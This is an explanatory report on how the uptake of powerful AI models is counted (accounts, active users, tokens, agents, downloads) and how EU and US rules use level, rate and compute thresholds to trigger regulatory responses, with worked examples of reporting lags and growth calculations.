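# Measuring sudden uptake of powerful AI models, and the thresholds that trigger government responses

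## What sudden uptake is, and the steps from a count to a response

Uptake is the use of an artificial intelligence (AI) model by people and organisations after its release. Companies and researchers measure it in users, requests sent to the model, tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) or revenue. Uptake is sudden when it climbs within days or weeks to millions of people or thousands of firms. To respond, an authority needs a count of the use, a way to tell that the count has jumped, and the legal power to act. Usually the company has the count and the authority has the legal power, so a good deal of time can pass before the authority can act on the count.

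According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, some models do harm roughly in proportion to their number of users, and the case for strict rules on those models grows with that number. If uptake is sudden, a fault that would have affected a few thousand early customers can reach a whole country before the developer fixes it.

### Models and products

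Governments worry most about frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models of their time. Developers expect these models to do well at a broad range of tasks, but they cannot easily predict all of a model's abilities before building it, or even list them all soon afterwards. People discover some abilities only by using the model, so a sudden rise in use leads to both welcome and unwelcome discoveries sooner.

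A law that used the phrase "frontier model" without defining it would leave companies unsure whether it covered them, so policymakers have written their own terms. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, used the term "dual-use foundation models". The European Union's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", a category whose providers have extra duties.

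A model is a trained program, a large set of numbers that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A product is the app, website or word processor button through which people use a model, and it adds accounts, filters, search tools and a price. ChatGPT is a product of the American company OpenAI, and the models it uses have their own names and version numbers.

Models and products do not match one to one. A developer can use a model in its own chatbot and also sell access to it through an application programming interface (API), a connection over which other companies' software sends requests. A bank's help desk and a school's tutoring app may then run on the same model under different names. A company can also replace the model behind a product overnight, without users doing anything.

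The distinction between a model and an app affects how uptake is counted. If the owner of a chatbot with 100 million monthly users swaps in a new model, that model would go from no users to nearly 100 million within a month, while the chatbot's own user count would stay the same. An app built on a two-year-old model can also become popular, and its user count can then rise sharply even though the authorities have known about the model for years.

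In EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms and search engines, counts the users of a service, while the AI Act takes into account the users of a model. A figure gathered for one law can be nearly useless for the other. When the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine in August 2026, OpenAI's published figure was 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, which covers only the search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, call this a slice of the product's user base, because people can chat with the model without searching the web. The figure can't be used to work out the uptake of a particular model.

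### From a jump in use to a duty

Seven steps separate a jump in use from a measure that binds someone:

1. Use rises.
2. Someone counts it, in most cases the company whose servers handle the requests.
3. The count reaches an authority, because the company publishes it, notifies it or answers a request for it.
4. Someone calculates an average or a growth rate over a fixed stretch of time.
5. The result crosses a threshold.
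6. An authority decides, for example by designating the service, which means placing it formally in a category with heavier duties.
7. The duties apply, often after a period of grace.

The time a response takes is the sum of the delays at each step. The DSA is a good example of how these delays add up, because its steps are dated.

The DSA requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average monthly active recipients, the law's term for monthly users, at least once every six months. The official *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023) describes the figure as an average over the past six months, so it responds slowly to a sudden rise in use. Suppose a search service has 10 million monthly users in the EU, jumps to 100 million in a single month and stays there. Its monthly count passes the DSA's threshold of 45 million in the first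 month, but its six-month average is 25 million after one month and 40 million after two, and passes the threshold only after three, at 55 million.

The decision and the grace period add to the delay. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that OpenAI's figure of 159.1 million was an average over the six months to 31 March 2026. The Commission made its decision on 31 August, five months after that period ended. The company then had four months to comply, until January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. In total, there were nine months between the end of the counting period and the start of the duties.

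If the invented service has the same nine months and its reporting periods end on 31 March and 30 September, the date of the jump matters a great deal.

| | Jump on 1 January | Jump on 1 February |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month average on 31 March | 55 million | 40 million |
| First reported average above 45 million | 31 March | 30 September |
| Decision, five months later | end of August | end of February |
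| Duties apply, four months after that | end of December | end of June |
| Total delay from the jump | 12 months | 17 months |

Launching one month later gives the company five more months without duties. The Commission can prevent this extra delay, but only if it thinks to ask the provider for a figure that is current on the day of the request. The provider must then answer without undue delay, under Article 24 as reproduced in *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a copy of the law from the compliance firm Prighter. For the February jump, a request at the end of April would have produced an average of 55 million and cut the total back to twelve months.

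Even in the quicker case, nine of the twelve months come after the number is known, so better counting would not shorten them. The five months for the decision are based on a single case, which was unusual because ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to receive this designation. A more familiar kind of service might get its decision sooner. The other four months are a grace period that applies generally.

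The AI Act sets a much shorter deadline, though it does not depend on how much a model is used. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the Act's condition of "high-impact capabilities", or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. With the notification, the provider may submit arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission must consider them.

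These steps assume that a rule already exists. If none does, an authority has to write one first, which can take longer than all the other steps combined. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, an American agency must normally publish a proposal, take comments, respond to them and publish a final rule, which takes several months to several years. The agency must then wait at least another 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect. For rules with large economic effects, White House review typically adds several more months. An agency can skip some of these stages for "good cause", and in October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule against selling certain advanced AI chips to China.

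A trigger is a rule, fixed beforehand, that starts a specified response when a measured value crosses a threshold. Its appeal is that it settles where the threshold should lie before the jump comes. However, a fixed threshold becomes outdated. In the 1990s, the United States defined a supercomputer, for its export controls, by the number of operations per second that the machine could theoretically perform. Ordinary commercial computers soon met that definition. The Clinton administration had to raise the number repeatedly, and the metric itself eventually became obsolete, which left the controls ineffective at best for several years.

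### Level triggers and rate triggers

A level trigger, such as the one in the DSA, responds to the amount of use. Under Article 33, as Prighter reproduces it, the DSA's heaviest duties apply only to services that both have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and have been designated by the Commission.

A rate trigger depends on how fast use is growing. For example, a hypothetical rule would require a provider to notify an authority as soon as its model's weekly users double within four weeks.

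A level trigger and a rate trigger can produce opposite results for the same service. A chatbot with 300 million users that grows by 1% a month sets off the level trigger but never the rate trigger. A new app with 200,000 users that doubles every week sets off the rate trigger after the first week but does not pass the level threshold of 45 million until the eighth. The advantage of a rate trigger is this earlier warning, seven weeks in this case. However, a student project that grows from 50 users to 100 would also set it off, so a workable rate trigger needs a minimum size, which is itself a level threshold.

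Most rules in force that rely on user numbers are level triggers or close to it. Besides the DSA, one example is the AI Act's list of criteria for designating a model. According to Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a model's reach (how widely people and firms use it) counts as having a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The list also includes the number of registered end-users but sets no figure for it. The business-user criterion treats a model that took three years to gain its 10,000th business user the same as one that took three days. The number does not bind the Commission, which may designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, and which considers user numbers alongside evaluations of capability, scalability and access to tools.

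### Other things a rule can react to

Use is only one possible trigger, and lawmakers have more often reached for others.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is the most common way laws define frontier models, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*. Tested capability is what a model can do on standard sets of tasks or in safety evaluations. An incident is an event, such as a data leak or an attack carried out with the model's help, that can trigger a response even if the model has few users.

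Compute, capability and use can be assessed at different times. A developer can estimate compute before training begins. Capability can generally be measured only after training, though still before release. Use begins only after release, so a trigger that relies on it cannot prevent the launch, and its seven steps start when the public is already using the model.

Compute thresholds apply earlier than user thresholds, but they don't necessarily pick out the right models. The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, while several American measures set the line at 10^26. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, sees no strong technical basis for such definitions. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), by researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, defends a narrower use of compute thresholds,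 as a filter that picks out models for further scrutiny, because compute does not track every risk and better algorithms can produce an advanced model with less of it. A user threshold can serve as the same sort of filter, applied later and to different models.

### What may follow

The mildest measure is a request for documents and information. The European Commission's *Article 91* lays out its power under the AI Act to send one to the provider of a general-purpose model. According to Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for such models, can also evaluate a model, ask for corrective measures and impose sanctions where necessary.

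Designation under the DSA brings ongoing duties. The service must assess and reduce the risks it creates for elections, minors and public security, among other things, pay for an outside audit every year, and give vetted researchers access to data. Designation is not a finding of wrongdoing, but a company that then breaks the rules can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

The strongest responses include restricting a model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it, which the European Commission can ask a provider to do under *Article 93*. The article also covers measures to reduce a risk where an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the provider, and if the provider's model has systemic risk, the Commission can make binding any promises the provider offers there. Governments can also act outside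 such a framework, as several did when they restricted the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek within weeks of its rise in January 2025.

Leaving a category also takes time. The Commission revokes a DSA designation once a service has stayed below 45 million monthly users for a full year. Under the AI Act, a provider whose model the Commission has designated must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons. A service can also be designated after a fad has passed. If the invented search service had held its 100 million users from January to March and then fallen back to 10 million, its average on 31 March would still have been 55 million, and the Commission could have designated it in August, five months after most of its users had left.

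## What can be counted, and who holds the numbers

The invented search service counted only its monthly users. A real AI company can count accounts, active users, requests, tokens, paying firms, revenue and running agents, and any one of these can double while the others barely change. The unit an authority chooses therefore affects which kinds of sudden uptake it will notice.

### Accounts and active users

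Registered accounts are the easiest to count. The total rises with each sign-up and rarely falls, because few people close accounts they no longer use. Some people never use theirs at all. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) excludes from its study of how habits change after sign-up anyone who sent no message in their first 28 days. If a chatbot that used to work without a login begins to require one, millions of new accounts appear even though use hasn't changed.

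Active users are the people who used a service at least once in a given day, week or month. Suppose 30 million people each open a chatbot on one day a month, with their visits spread evenly. The chatbot has 30 million monthly users, 7 million weekly users and 1 million daily users. If they all start opening it every day, the daily figure rises thirtyfold and the monthly figure doesn't change. A monthly count is therefore good for detecting new users but poor for detecting when existing users open the service more often.

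Companies also decide what "active" means. In its regional growth figures, OpenAI counts adults as active if they sent a message in the seven days before the start of the month. Because this count is taken only once a month, it misses a surge that lasts from the 3rd to the 20th. The figures also show growth only relative to July 2023, so they can show that a region's users have tripled, but not whether the region started with 1 million or 50 million.

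### Requests, tokens and agents

The number of requests, or individual calls to the model, shows how heavily people use it, which a user count doesn't show. OpenAI found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first, so traffic can rise without any new users.

Measured usage depends on whether a company counts the prompts people type or every call its servers receive. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) compares ordinary chats with sessions in Claude Code, a tool in which the company's model Claude carries out tasks largely on its own. The median chat that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that does so contains one human prompt. Someone who moves this work from chat to Claude Code therefore appears to use the model less if the company counts prompts, but a count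 of calls can rise because the tool makes further calls to the model as it works.

Tokens measure the volume of text. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys what providers record and lists separate counts for input text, output text, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and stored text that it reuses. A company can report any of these or their sum, so token figures are hard to compare unless they are defined. Output tokens typically cost four to eight times as much as input tokens, according to *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025). A customer who starts uploading long documents can therefore raise the token count far more than the bill.

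The kind of task makes an even larger difference. Anthropic found that conversations about building apps use more than three times as many tokens as the median work conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many. If people switch from asking for explanations to building apps, token use can grow fifteenfold without any increase in conversations.

Agents widen the gap between the number of tokens generated and the number of people using AI. An agent is a program in which a model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a file system. Codex, an agent sold by OpenAI, accounted for 64% of business customers' output tokens across Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*. Yet *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of Codex usage data, found that such tools remained much less widely used than ChatGPT over the first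 half of 2026.

A small share of a firm's users can produce most of its tokens. Suppose all 1,000 employees of a firm use ChatGPT, 100 of them also use Codex, and Codex produces 64% of the firm's output tokens. Each Codex user then generates about 18 times as many tokens there as the average employee does in ChatGPT. If the firm added Codex without changing its use of ChatGPT, its output tokens rose to 2.8 times their earlier level while its user count stayed the same. OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work* notes that the 64% reflects both how often people use Codex and how much text each task produces.

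Counting messages would have missed much of this. OpenAI's *Introducing B2B Signals* reports that the number of messages explains only 36% of the gap in tokens per worker between the heaviest business users and typical firms. That gap has since widened. The top tenth of firms produced 2.6 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms in January 2026, and 8.3 times as many in June.

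Companies publish the number of people who use AI agents, but the number of agents running would be closer to what worries some governments. The second number can be much larger, because one person can start fifty agents in an afternoon and those agents can start others. Some run for seconds and others for hours. Before a company could report how many are running, someone would have to define when an agent starts and ends, and whether agents started by another agent count separately.

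### Firms, revenue and downloads

A count of paying firms is fairly reliable because it is based on contracts and invoices. However, it counts small and large firms equally and misses employees who use private accounts at work. It also doesn't change when a tool spreads inside a firm that is already a customer. OpenAI reports that the number of weekly Codex users in its customers' legal departments has grown 108-fold since February 2026, compared with fivefold among engineers. That growth could have happened without any new contracts. OpenAI gives no starting number, so the increase could be from 10 people to 1,080 or from 10,000 to more than a million.

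Revenue measures only paid use, and most use of a popular chatbot may be free. Revenue also depends on price. If a company halves its price and paid use doubles, revenue stays flat. A price rise can increase revenue without any increase in use, which could be mistaken for uptake.

Downloads can be counted for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained weights so that anyone can run a copy. The count reflects interest in a model rather than how much it is used. A firm can download a model once and serve a million customers with it, while an automated testing system can download the same files hundreds of times a day without serving any customers. The count also leaves out copies that people share elsewhere.

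### Where the figures come from

Providers' own logs are the best source of data on uptake. Ansari examined the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that all four count the tokens in each request and can link requests to an account. In principle, a provider can see a jump on the day it happens. Location is less certain, because the logs record the region that handled a request, which may not be where the user is. Detailed logs also expire. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google keeps its own for 90 days, or 60 for some of the most capable models. An authority that asks about a surge six months later may therefore get only totals.

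Outsiders rely on company announcements and indirect evidence of use. The fastest such evidence is an app store's ranking. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that DeepSeek's assistant overtook ChatGPT as the top free app in Apple's US store within days of its launch in January 2025. However, rankings do not show how many users an app has, and an app needs fewer installs to reach first place on a quiet day than on a busy one. Web traffic estimates do give numbers, but they cover only website visits and miss use through the phone app or an API.

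Researchers often get figures on individual models from OpenRouter, a service that passes its customers' requests to many models. *State of AI* (2026), which draws on 100 trillion tokens from the service, calls this data a representative cross-section of how developers and end-users work with language models. That seems too generous, since a firm that buys directly from OpenAI or Google does not appear in the data. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* uses OpenRouter's daily request and token totals for each model, and more cautiously limits its conclusions to general patterns on that platform.

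A single app can also distort OpenRouter's figures. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that only 35.8% of the applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in the latest month, and that the median application used one model for all its tokens. When a large app switches models, one model's share jumps and another's falls, even though the app's users have done nothing differently.

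Surveys can detect AI use that leaves no trace on any website, but people often don't know which model they are using. Results depend heavily on whom a survey asks. In Brazil, 32% of internet users and 17.5% of firms reported using AI in 2025, while Microsoft put use at 19.1% of the working-age population in early 2026. Exame's *17,8% do mundo já usa IA no trabalho* (2026) warns against treating the three figures as equivalent. Rewording a question, as the US Census Bureau did in its business survey, can make earlier and later results impossible to compare. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, rejects both surveys and public proxies as measures of a model's reach.

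### The usage studies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft regularly publish studies based on their own data, and these are more detailed than anything an outsider can produce. None of the studies gives a running total of use for each model.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages from the free and paid plans that individuals manage themselves. It excludes business accounts and Codex, so OpenAI says it probably underrepresents business and technical use. It ranks countries by messages per person but doesn't give the total number of messages. The 26 October update included messages from September, less than four weeks after the month ended. The separate figures for business customers are mostly ratios, rankings and growth factors.

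Anthropic's index now detects short events much more quickly, because the June 2026 edition samples conversations every day, while earlier editions each drew on a seven-day sample. On 14 April, the day before the American tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and on 16 April they dropped sharply. But the index reports shares of conversations, so its figures would not change if use of Claude doubled overnight and people kept asking the same mix of questions.

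Microsoft's study covers whole countries. Misra and colleagues start from the share of Windows users who visit known AI sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They then multiply three numbers:

AI user share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of people with a desktop device) × (mobile scaling factor)

The mobile factor assumes that people divide their AI use between phone and computer as they do the rest of their internet use. The calculation also subtracts an estimate of the number of people who use both, to avoid counting them twice.

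Many people, particularly in parts of Europe, refuse to send Microsoft their usage data. Where the share of people who agree is below the world average, the country's estimate is a weighted average of its own figure and the global one. If the agreement rate is half the world average, each figure gets half the weight. Suppose that 20% of Microsoft users in such a country use AI, that this doubles to 40%, and that the global figure stays at 15%. The adjusted figure rises from 17.5% to 27.5%, an increase of 10 percentage points instead of 20. The method makes estimates from thin data steadier, but it understates sudden changes in the countries where Microsoft has the least data.

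It is unclear who counts as a user in Microsoft's figures. Il Sole 24 Ore's *A livello globale, il 17,8% degli adulti in età lavorativa* (2026) says they cover people who interact with AI for at least 90 minutes a month. Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026) says they cover people who used any generative AI tool during the period. Misra and colleagues do apply a 90-minute filter, but they say it removes infrequent users who would pull the AI figure down. The 90 minutes probably refer to computer use in general, because removing light users of AI would lower the figure. Microsoft concedes in *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) that the measure is imperfect.

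Publication delays differ as much as the methods. Anthropic (2026) published its November 2025 data on 15 January. Its next edition used conversations from 5 to 12 February and came out on 24 March, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* (2026). Microsoft's figures for the second quarter of 2026 reached the press on 21 September. The table's entries for app stores, traffic estimates and surveys are rough because practice varies between publishers.

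| Source | Unit | Publisher | Frequency | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's logs | Accounts, requests, tokens | Nobody; the provider holds them | Continuous | Almost none for the provider |
| Company announcements | Usually rounded user totals | The provider | Irregular | The provider decides |
| App-store ranks | Position in a list | Apple, Google | At least daily | Hours to a day |
| Traffic and audience estimates | Visits, monthly users | Firms such as Semrush and Sensor Tower | Often monthly | Days to weeks |
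| Model-routing service | Requests and tokens by model | OpenRouter | Daily | About a day |
| Household and firm surveys | Share of people or firms | Statistical offices, pollsters, consultancies | Fortnightly to yearly | Weeks to months |
| Signals, individuals | Shares of messages, country ranks | OpenAI | Monthly data | About 4 weeks |
| Signals, businesses | Token ratios, growth factors | OpenAI | Recurring | Not stated |
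| Economic Index | Shares of conversations | Anthropic | Every two or three months | About 6 weeks |
| AI diffusion report | Share of working-age people | Microsoft | Quarterly | About 12 weeks for the second quarter of 2026 |

### Two counts of ChatGPT

Public counts nearly always cover products rather than individual models, so it is hard to compare different counts of one model's users in the same month. The figures for ChatGPT in May 2026 come close to allowing this. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* (2026), a software vendor's compilation and so not the strongest source, cites an estimate by the research firm Sensor Tower that ChatGPT had more than 1.1 billion monthly users that month. OpenAI announces weekly users instead, and reported more than 900 million earlier in 2026 and more than 1 billion in August. If growth was steady, ChatGPT had perhaps 950 million weekly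 users in May.

The gap of 150 million need not be an error. A person who opens ChatGPT once a month is in the monthly count but in only one of the weekly ones. If both figures are right, 86% of monthly users use ChatGPT in any given week. That is possible for a product people use out of habit, but Sensor Tower's monthly estimate may also be too low, because the firm has to infer use from outside. If only 70% of monthly users came back each week, 950 million weekly users would mean about 1.36 billion monthly users, and Sensor Tower would have missed some 260 million people. OpenAI could resolve the question by publishing a monthly figure for May.

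A trigger set at 1 billion users would have gone off by May on Sensor Tower's count and in August on OpenAI's.

### Why open-weight and business use are hardest to see

When a company runs its own model, every request passes through its servers, but the developer of an open-weight model receives none of the requests when someone else runs it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that developers of such models often cannot monitor use at all. Ansari treats models on private hardware as a limit on the coverage of his survey of commercial providers. Outsiders cannot see this use either. A model on a hospital's own computers has no public website for Microsoft to recognise, and its requests never reach OpenRouter. A widely downloaded open-weight model could therefore spread through thousands of firms while every public measure of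 its use stayed low.

Business use is hard to count for a different reason. Suppose a bank with two million customers puts a model behind its help desk. The model's provider sees one account with a lot of traffic. It can count the tokens but usually not the people, and the customers may not know they are talking to that model, so a survey could miss them too. If the bank buys the model through a cloud company, even the provider's statistics can be incomplete. Anthropic's index, for example, includes only API traffic that comes to Anthropic directly, although Amazon and Google also sell access to Claude.

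Commercial secrecy adds to this. Providers have good reasons to announce a record number of users but few to reveal how much a given industry depends on them. Large customers may also insist that the provider keep as little data as possible. OpenAI, for example, will not retain the content of approved customers' requests if they choose that option. If the customer is a bank, this protects its clients, but it also leaves less information for anyone who later wants to know what the bank used the model for.

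### What an authority can demand

EU authorities can obtain some of these figures. Services regularly report their monthly user numbers under the DSA. The Commission can also obtain information from a model's provider under Article 91 of the AI Act, but only if it requests it. This information could include the numbers of registered business users, end-users, requests and tokens. Ansari points out that the thresholds based on training compute impose no duties on inference, the running of a model after its training.

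The technical obstacles to regular reporting are small. Providers already meter tokens for billing, and Ansari expects they could soon comply with an order to account for them. Verifying the reports is harder. He rates such mechanisms as ready only where the company cooperates, and none of the four providers he examined lets an outsider verify cryptographically, through its API, which model handled a request. An authority that orders a company to report its token counts still has to trust those counts or send auditors.

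Authorities mostly learn about worldwide weekly users, revenue at companies that do not publish accounts, and the growth of agents from announcements. A government without a power like Article 91 has to get nearly all its information this way. Ball includes information on model usage among the safeguards that developers might provide to the government and the public, but his proposed scheme would be voluntary. Firms that joined would receive protection from liability when users misuse their models.

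A legal power to request data on the uptake of open-weight models helps only if someone has the data. Cloud companies can count requests to the copies they host, and download sites can count downloads. But Article 91 applies to the model's provider, so the Commission may need another legal basis to question a cloud company that only hosts someone else's model. Often no one keeps a central count for copies on private computers.

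## Calculating growth and telling a jump from noise

An authority can calculate how fast a model's use is growing from counts taken on two dates. The result depends heavily on which dates it compares, so the same history can look like a boom or a slowdown.

### Growth factor and doubling time

The growth factor is the later count divided by the earlier one:

growth factor = use at the end of the period / use at the start

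A service that goes from 20 million users to 30 million has a growth factor of 1.5, or growth of 50%. That is fast for a month and slow for three years, so analysts often convert the factor into a doubling time, the time use would take to double at the same rate:

doubling time = length of the period × ln 2 / ln (growth factor)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ln 2 is about 0.693. If the service took six months to go from 20 to 30 million, its doubling time is 6 × 0.693 / 0.405, or about 10 months. The formula assumes that use grew by the same percentage every month, but not that this growth will continue.

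Percentage increases are easy to misread as factors. *ChatGPT becomes fastest app in history to reach 1 billion monthly users* (Shah, 2026) reports Sensor Tower estimates that ChatGPT grew by 62% in a year, Anthropic's Claude by 640% and Meta AI by 973%. Growth of 640% is a factor of 7.4, because the increase is added to the original 100%. At these rates, the doubling times are about 17 months for ChatGPT, 4 for Claude and 3.5 for Meta AI.

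Small services reach high growth factors more easily than large ones. OpenAI reported that weekly users of Codex grew fivefold to just over 2 million, which means about 1.6 million more people. ChatGPT grew by only about an eighth between October 2025 and February 2026, but added 100 million.

Measured growth also depends on the unit. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the company's figures with those from 2023 (Tech.eu, *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*, 2025). The number of developers had doubled from 2 million to 4 million, weekly ChatGPT users had grown more than eightfold, from 100 million to more than 800 million, and tokens processed through the API more than twentyfold, from 300 million a minute to more than 6 billion.

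A long comparison period can hide a jump. If a service has the same number of users for 48 weeks and then doubles in four, a comparison with the previous year gives a doubling time of twelve months, while a comparison with the previous month gives four weeks. A very short period can make a brief spike look like a trend. After OpenAI announced a contract with the Pentagon on 28 February 2026, people uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as on the day before, according to Shah. That implies a doubling time of about 12 hours for uninstalls. Yet WAM's *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time* (2026) reports Sensor Tower's estimate that the app passed 1 billion monthly users in May.

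Companies sometimes annualise growth, which means they calculate how much something would grow in a year if the latest rate continued. To annualise one quarter's growth, they raise the growth factor to the fourth power. If use triples in a quarter, the annualised factor is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. A claim of eightyfold annualised growth after one quarter is therefore based on an actual rise of about threefold, projected forward at the same rate for three more quarters.

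Companies usually calculate annualised revenue by multiplying one month's revenue by twelve. Unlike annualised growth, this assumes that growth stops rather than continues. OpenAI says in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* that its advertising business reached $1 billion in annualised revenue less than 200 days after launch. If OpenAI used this method, the business earned about $83 million that month.

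### ChatGPT's weekly users

OpenAI has announced ChatGPT's weekly users often enough to show how much the choice of dates affects the calculated growth. The table uses a list of these announcements from *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, with exact dates from other coverage where available.

| Period | Weekly users, millions | Growth factor | Doubling time |
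|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to August 2024 | 100 to 200 | 2.0 | 9 months |
| August 2024 to February 2025 | 200 to 400 | 2.0 | 6 months |
| February to end of March 2025 | 400 to 500 | 1.25 | 3 to 6 months |
| End of March to early October 2025 | 500 to 800 | 1.6 | 9 months |
| Early October 2025 to 27 February 2026 | 800 to 900 | 1.13 | 28 months |
| 27 February to end of August 2026 | 900 to 1,000 | 1.11 | 40 months |
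| End of August to 29 September 2026 | 1,000 to 1,200 | 1.2 | Under 4 months |

Over the longer run, growth slowed. The doubling time increased from about 9 months between March and October 2025 to about 20 months over the following year, when the count rose from 800 million to 1.2 billion. The number of people added each month also fell, from about 48 million to 34 million.

OpenAI announces round numbers, usually with the words "more than", so these doubling times are approximate. If it always rounds down to the nearest 100 million, "more than 800 million" could mean almost 900 million. The doubling time could then have been from 7 to 15 months in the first period and from 17 to 28 in the second. The two ranges don't overlap, so rounding alone can't explain the slowdown.

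OpenAI seems to have expected the earlier pace to last. It had hoped to reach 1 billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). To get there from 800 million in early October, ChatGPT would have needed a doubling time of about 9 months, the same as over the spring and summer.

Rounding matters far more over short periods. The count had probably passed 1 billion well before the end of August, so the last row of the table probably makes growth look more sudden than it was. The Information reported on 28 July that ChatGPT was close to 1 billion. If the rise to 1.2 billion began then, it took two months, and the doubling time was about 8 months rather than 4. *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026), from the Russian business news agency ПРАЙМ, reports that OpenAI gave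 the figure of 1.2 billion on 29 September. *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), from Mediasat, reports that the company still put the number at more than 1.2 billion on 2 December. With the same rounding, use could have risen or fallen by 8% between those two dates.

An authority that had only these announcements could say with some confidence that ChatGPT grew more slowly in 2026 than in 2025, but it could not tell whether use jumped in September.

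### How far a trailing average lags behind

A trailing average is the mean over a fixed period ending now, such as the DSA's six months. It smooths out brief swings but lags behind sudden changes, as in the example of the hypothetical search service.

The delay can be calculated for a service that grows steadily. Let T be its doubling time and w the length of the averaging window, both in months. If current use is U, then use s months ago was U × 2^(−s/T). Adding up this curve over the window and dividing by w gives the average:

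average = U × (1 − 2^(−w/T)) / ((w/T) × ln 2)

Current use is therefore higher than the average by this ratio:

ratio = (w/T) × ln 2 / (1 − 2^(−w/T))

When the average reaches a threshold, actual use is already at the threshold times this ratio. The lag is the time use took to grow by that much:

lag = T × log₂ (ratio)

If use doubles every month, current use is about 4.2 times its six-month average (4.16 / 0.984), and the average lags current use by about 2.1 months. A service would have about 190 million users by the time its average reached a threshold of 45 million.

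| Doubling time | Lag of a six-month average | Actual use when the average reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1.5 months | 8.3 times the threshold |
| One month | 2.1 months | 4.2 times |
| Six months | 2.8 months | 1.4 times |
| Twenty months | 2.9 months | 1.1 times |

The lag is at most three months, half the window, and it is shorter for services that grow faster. But the overshoot is much larger for those services, so the average works worst when a quick response matters most. The six-month average in EU law uses monthly counts rather than a continuous record, which shortens the lag by about half a month, to 1.6 months when use doubles monthly and 2.3 months when it doubles every six months.

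If use jumps once and then stays level, a different formula applies:

lag = w × (threshold − old use) / (new use − old use)

For the search service's jump from 10 million users to 100 million, the formula shows that the average would reach 45 million in 2.3 months, or three months if users are counted monthly. It would take about 16 days after a jump to 400 million, but nearly six months after a jump to 46 million.

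A shorter window reduces the lag but leaves more noise. If monthly counts vary at random around their true level, averaging six of them reduces the variation by a factor of √6, or about 2.4. A three-month average would cut the maximum lag to 1.5 months but leave about 40% more noise than a six-month average.

The average causes less trouble for measuring the growth rate when growth is steady, because it grows at the same rate as use itself and so gives the correct doubling time. But if growth suddenly speeds up, the average takes a full window to show the new rate. A rate trigger based on a six-month average would therefore be slow to detect the change it was meant to catch.

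### Jumps that mean something else

A rise in the count can be far too large for chance and still not mean that more people have taken up a model.

School terms can cause seasonal changes in use. Suppose students make up a quarter of a chatbot's users and half of them stop using it over the summer. The user count falls by 12.5%, then rises by 14% when they return. ChatGPT's announced user count rose by 14% between August and early October 2025, from 700 million to 800 million, and by about 20% over roughly the same weeks of 2026. The start of the school year may explain part of both rises, but two autumns are not enough to tell. Comparing a count with the same month of the previous year removes most seasonal effects, but this requires at least a year of data, and many models are replaced sooner.

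A viral feature brings in real people who may soon leave. If millions try a new picture tool on the 3rd of the month and never return, they still count as monthly users until the month ends. A rule could require the rise to last for two periods in a row, though this would delay the trigger by one period.

When a company replaces the model behind its chatbot, use of the new model jumps, but the combined total for all the company's models hardly changes, which would reveal the switch. Whether the jump counts as a false alarm depends on the purpose of the rule. An authority worried about untested abilities has good reason to react, since millions of people have begun to use a new model overnight, but one worried about people's growing dependence on chatbots does not.

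Bots can inflate the number of both accounts and requests. Signs of this are a sudden change in requests per account, or a handful of customers producing a large share of the growth. Removing bots creates a false drop. Agents make it harder to separate bot traffic from real use, because an automated request may still be part of someone's work.

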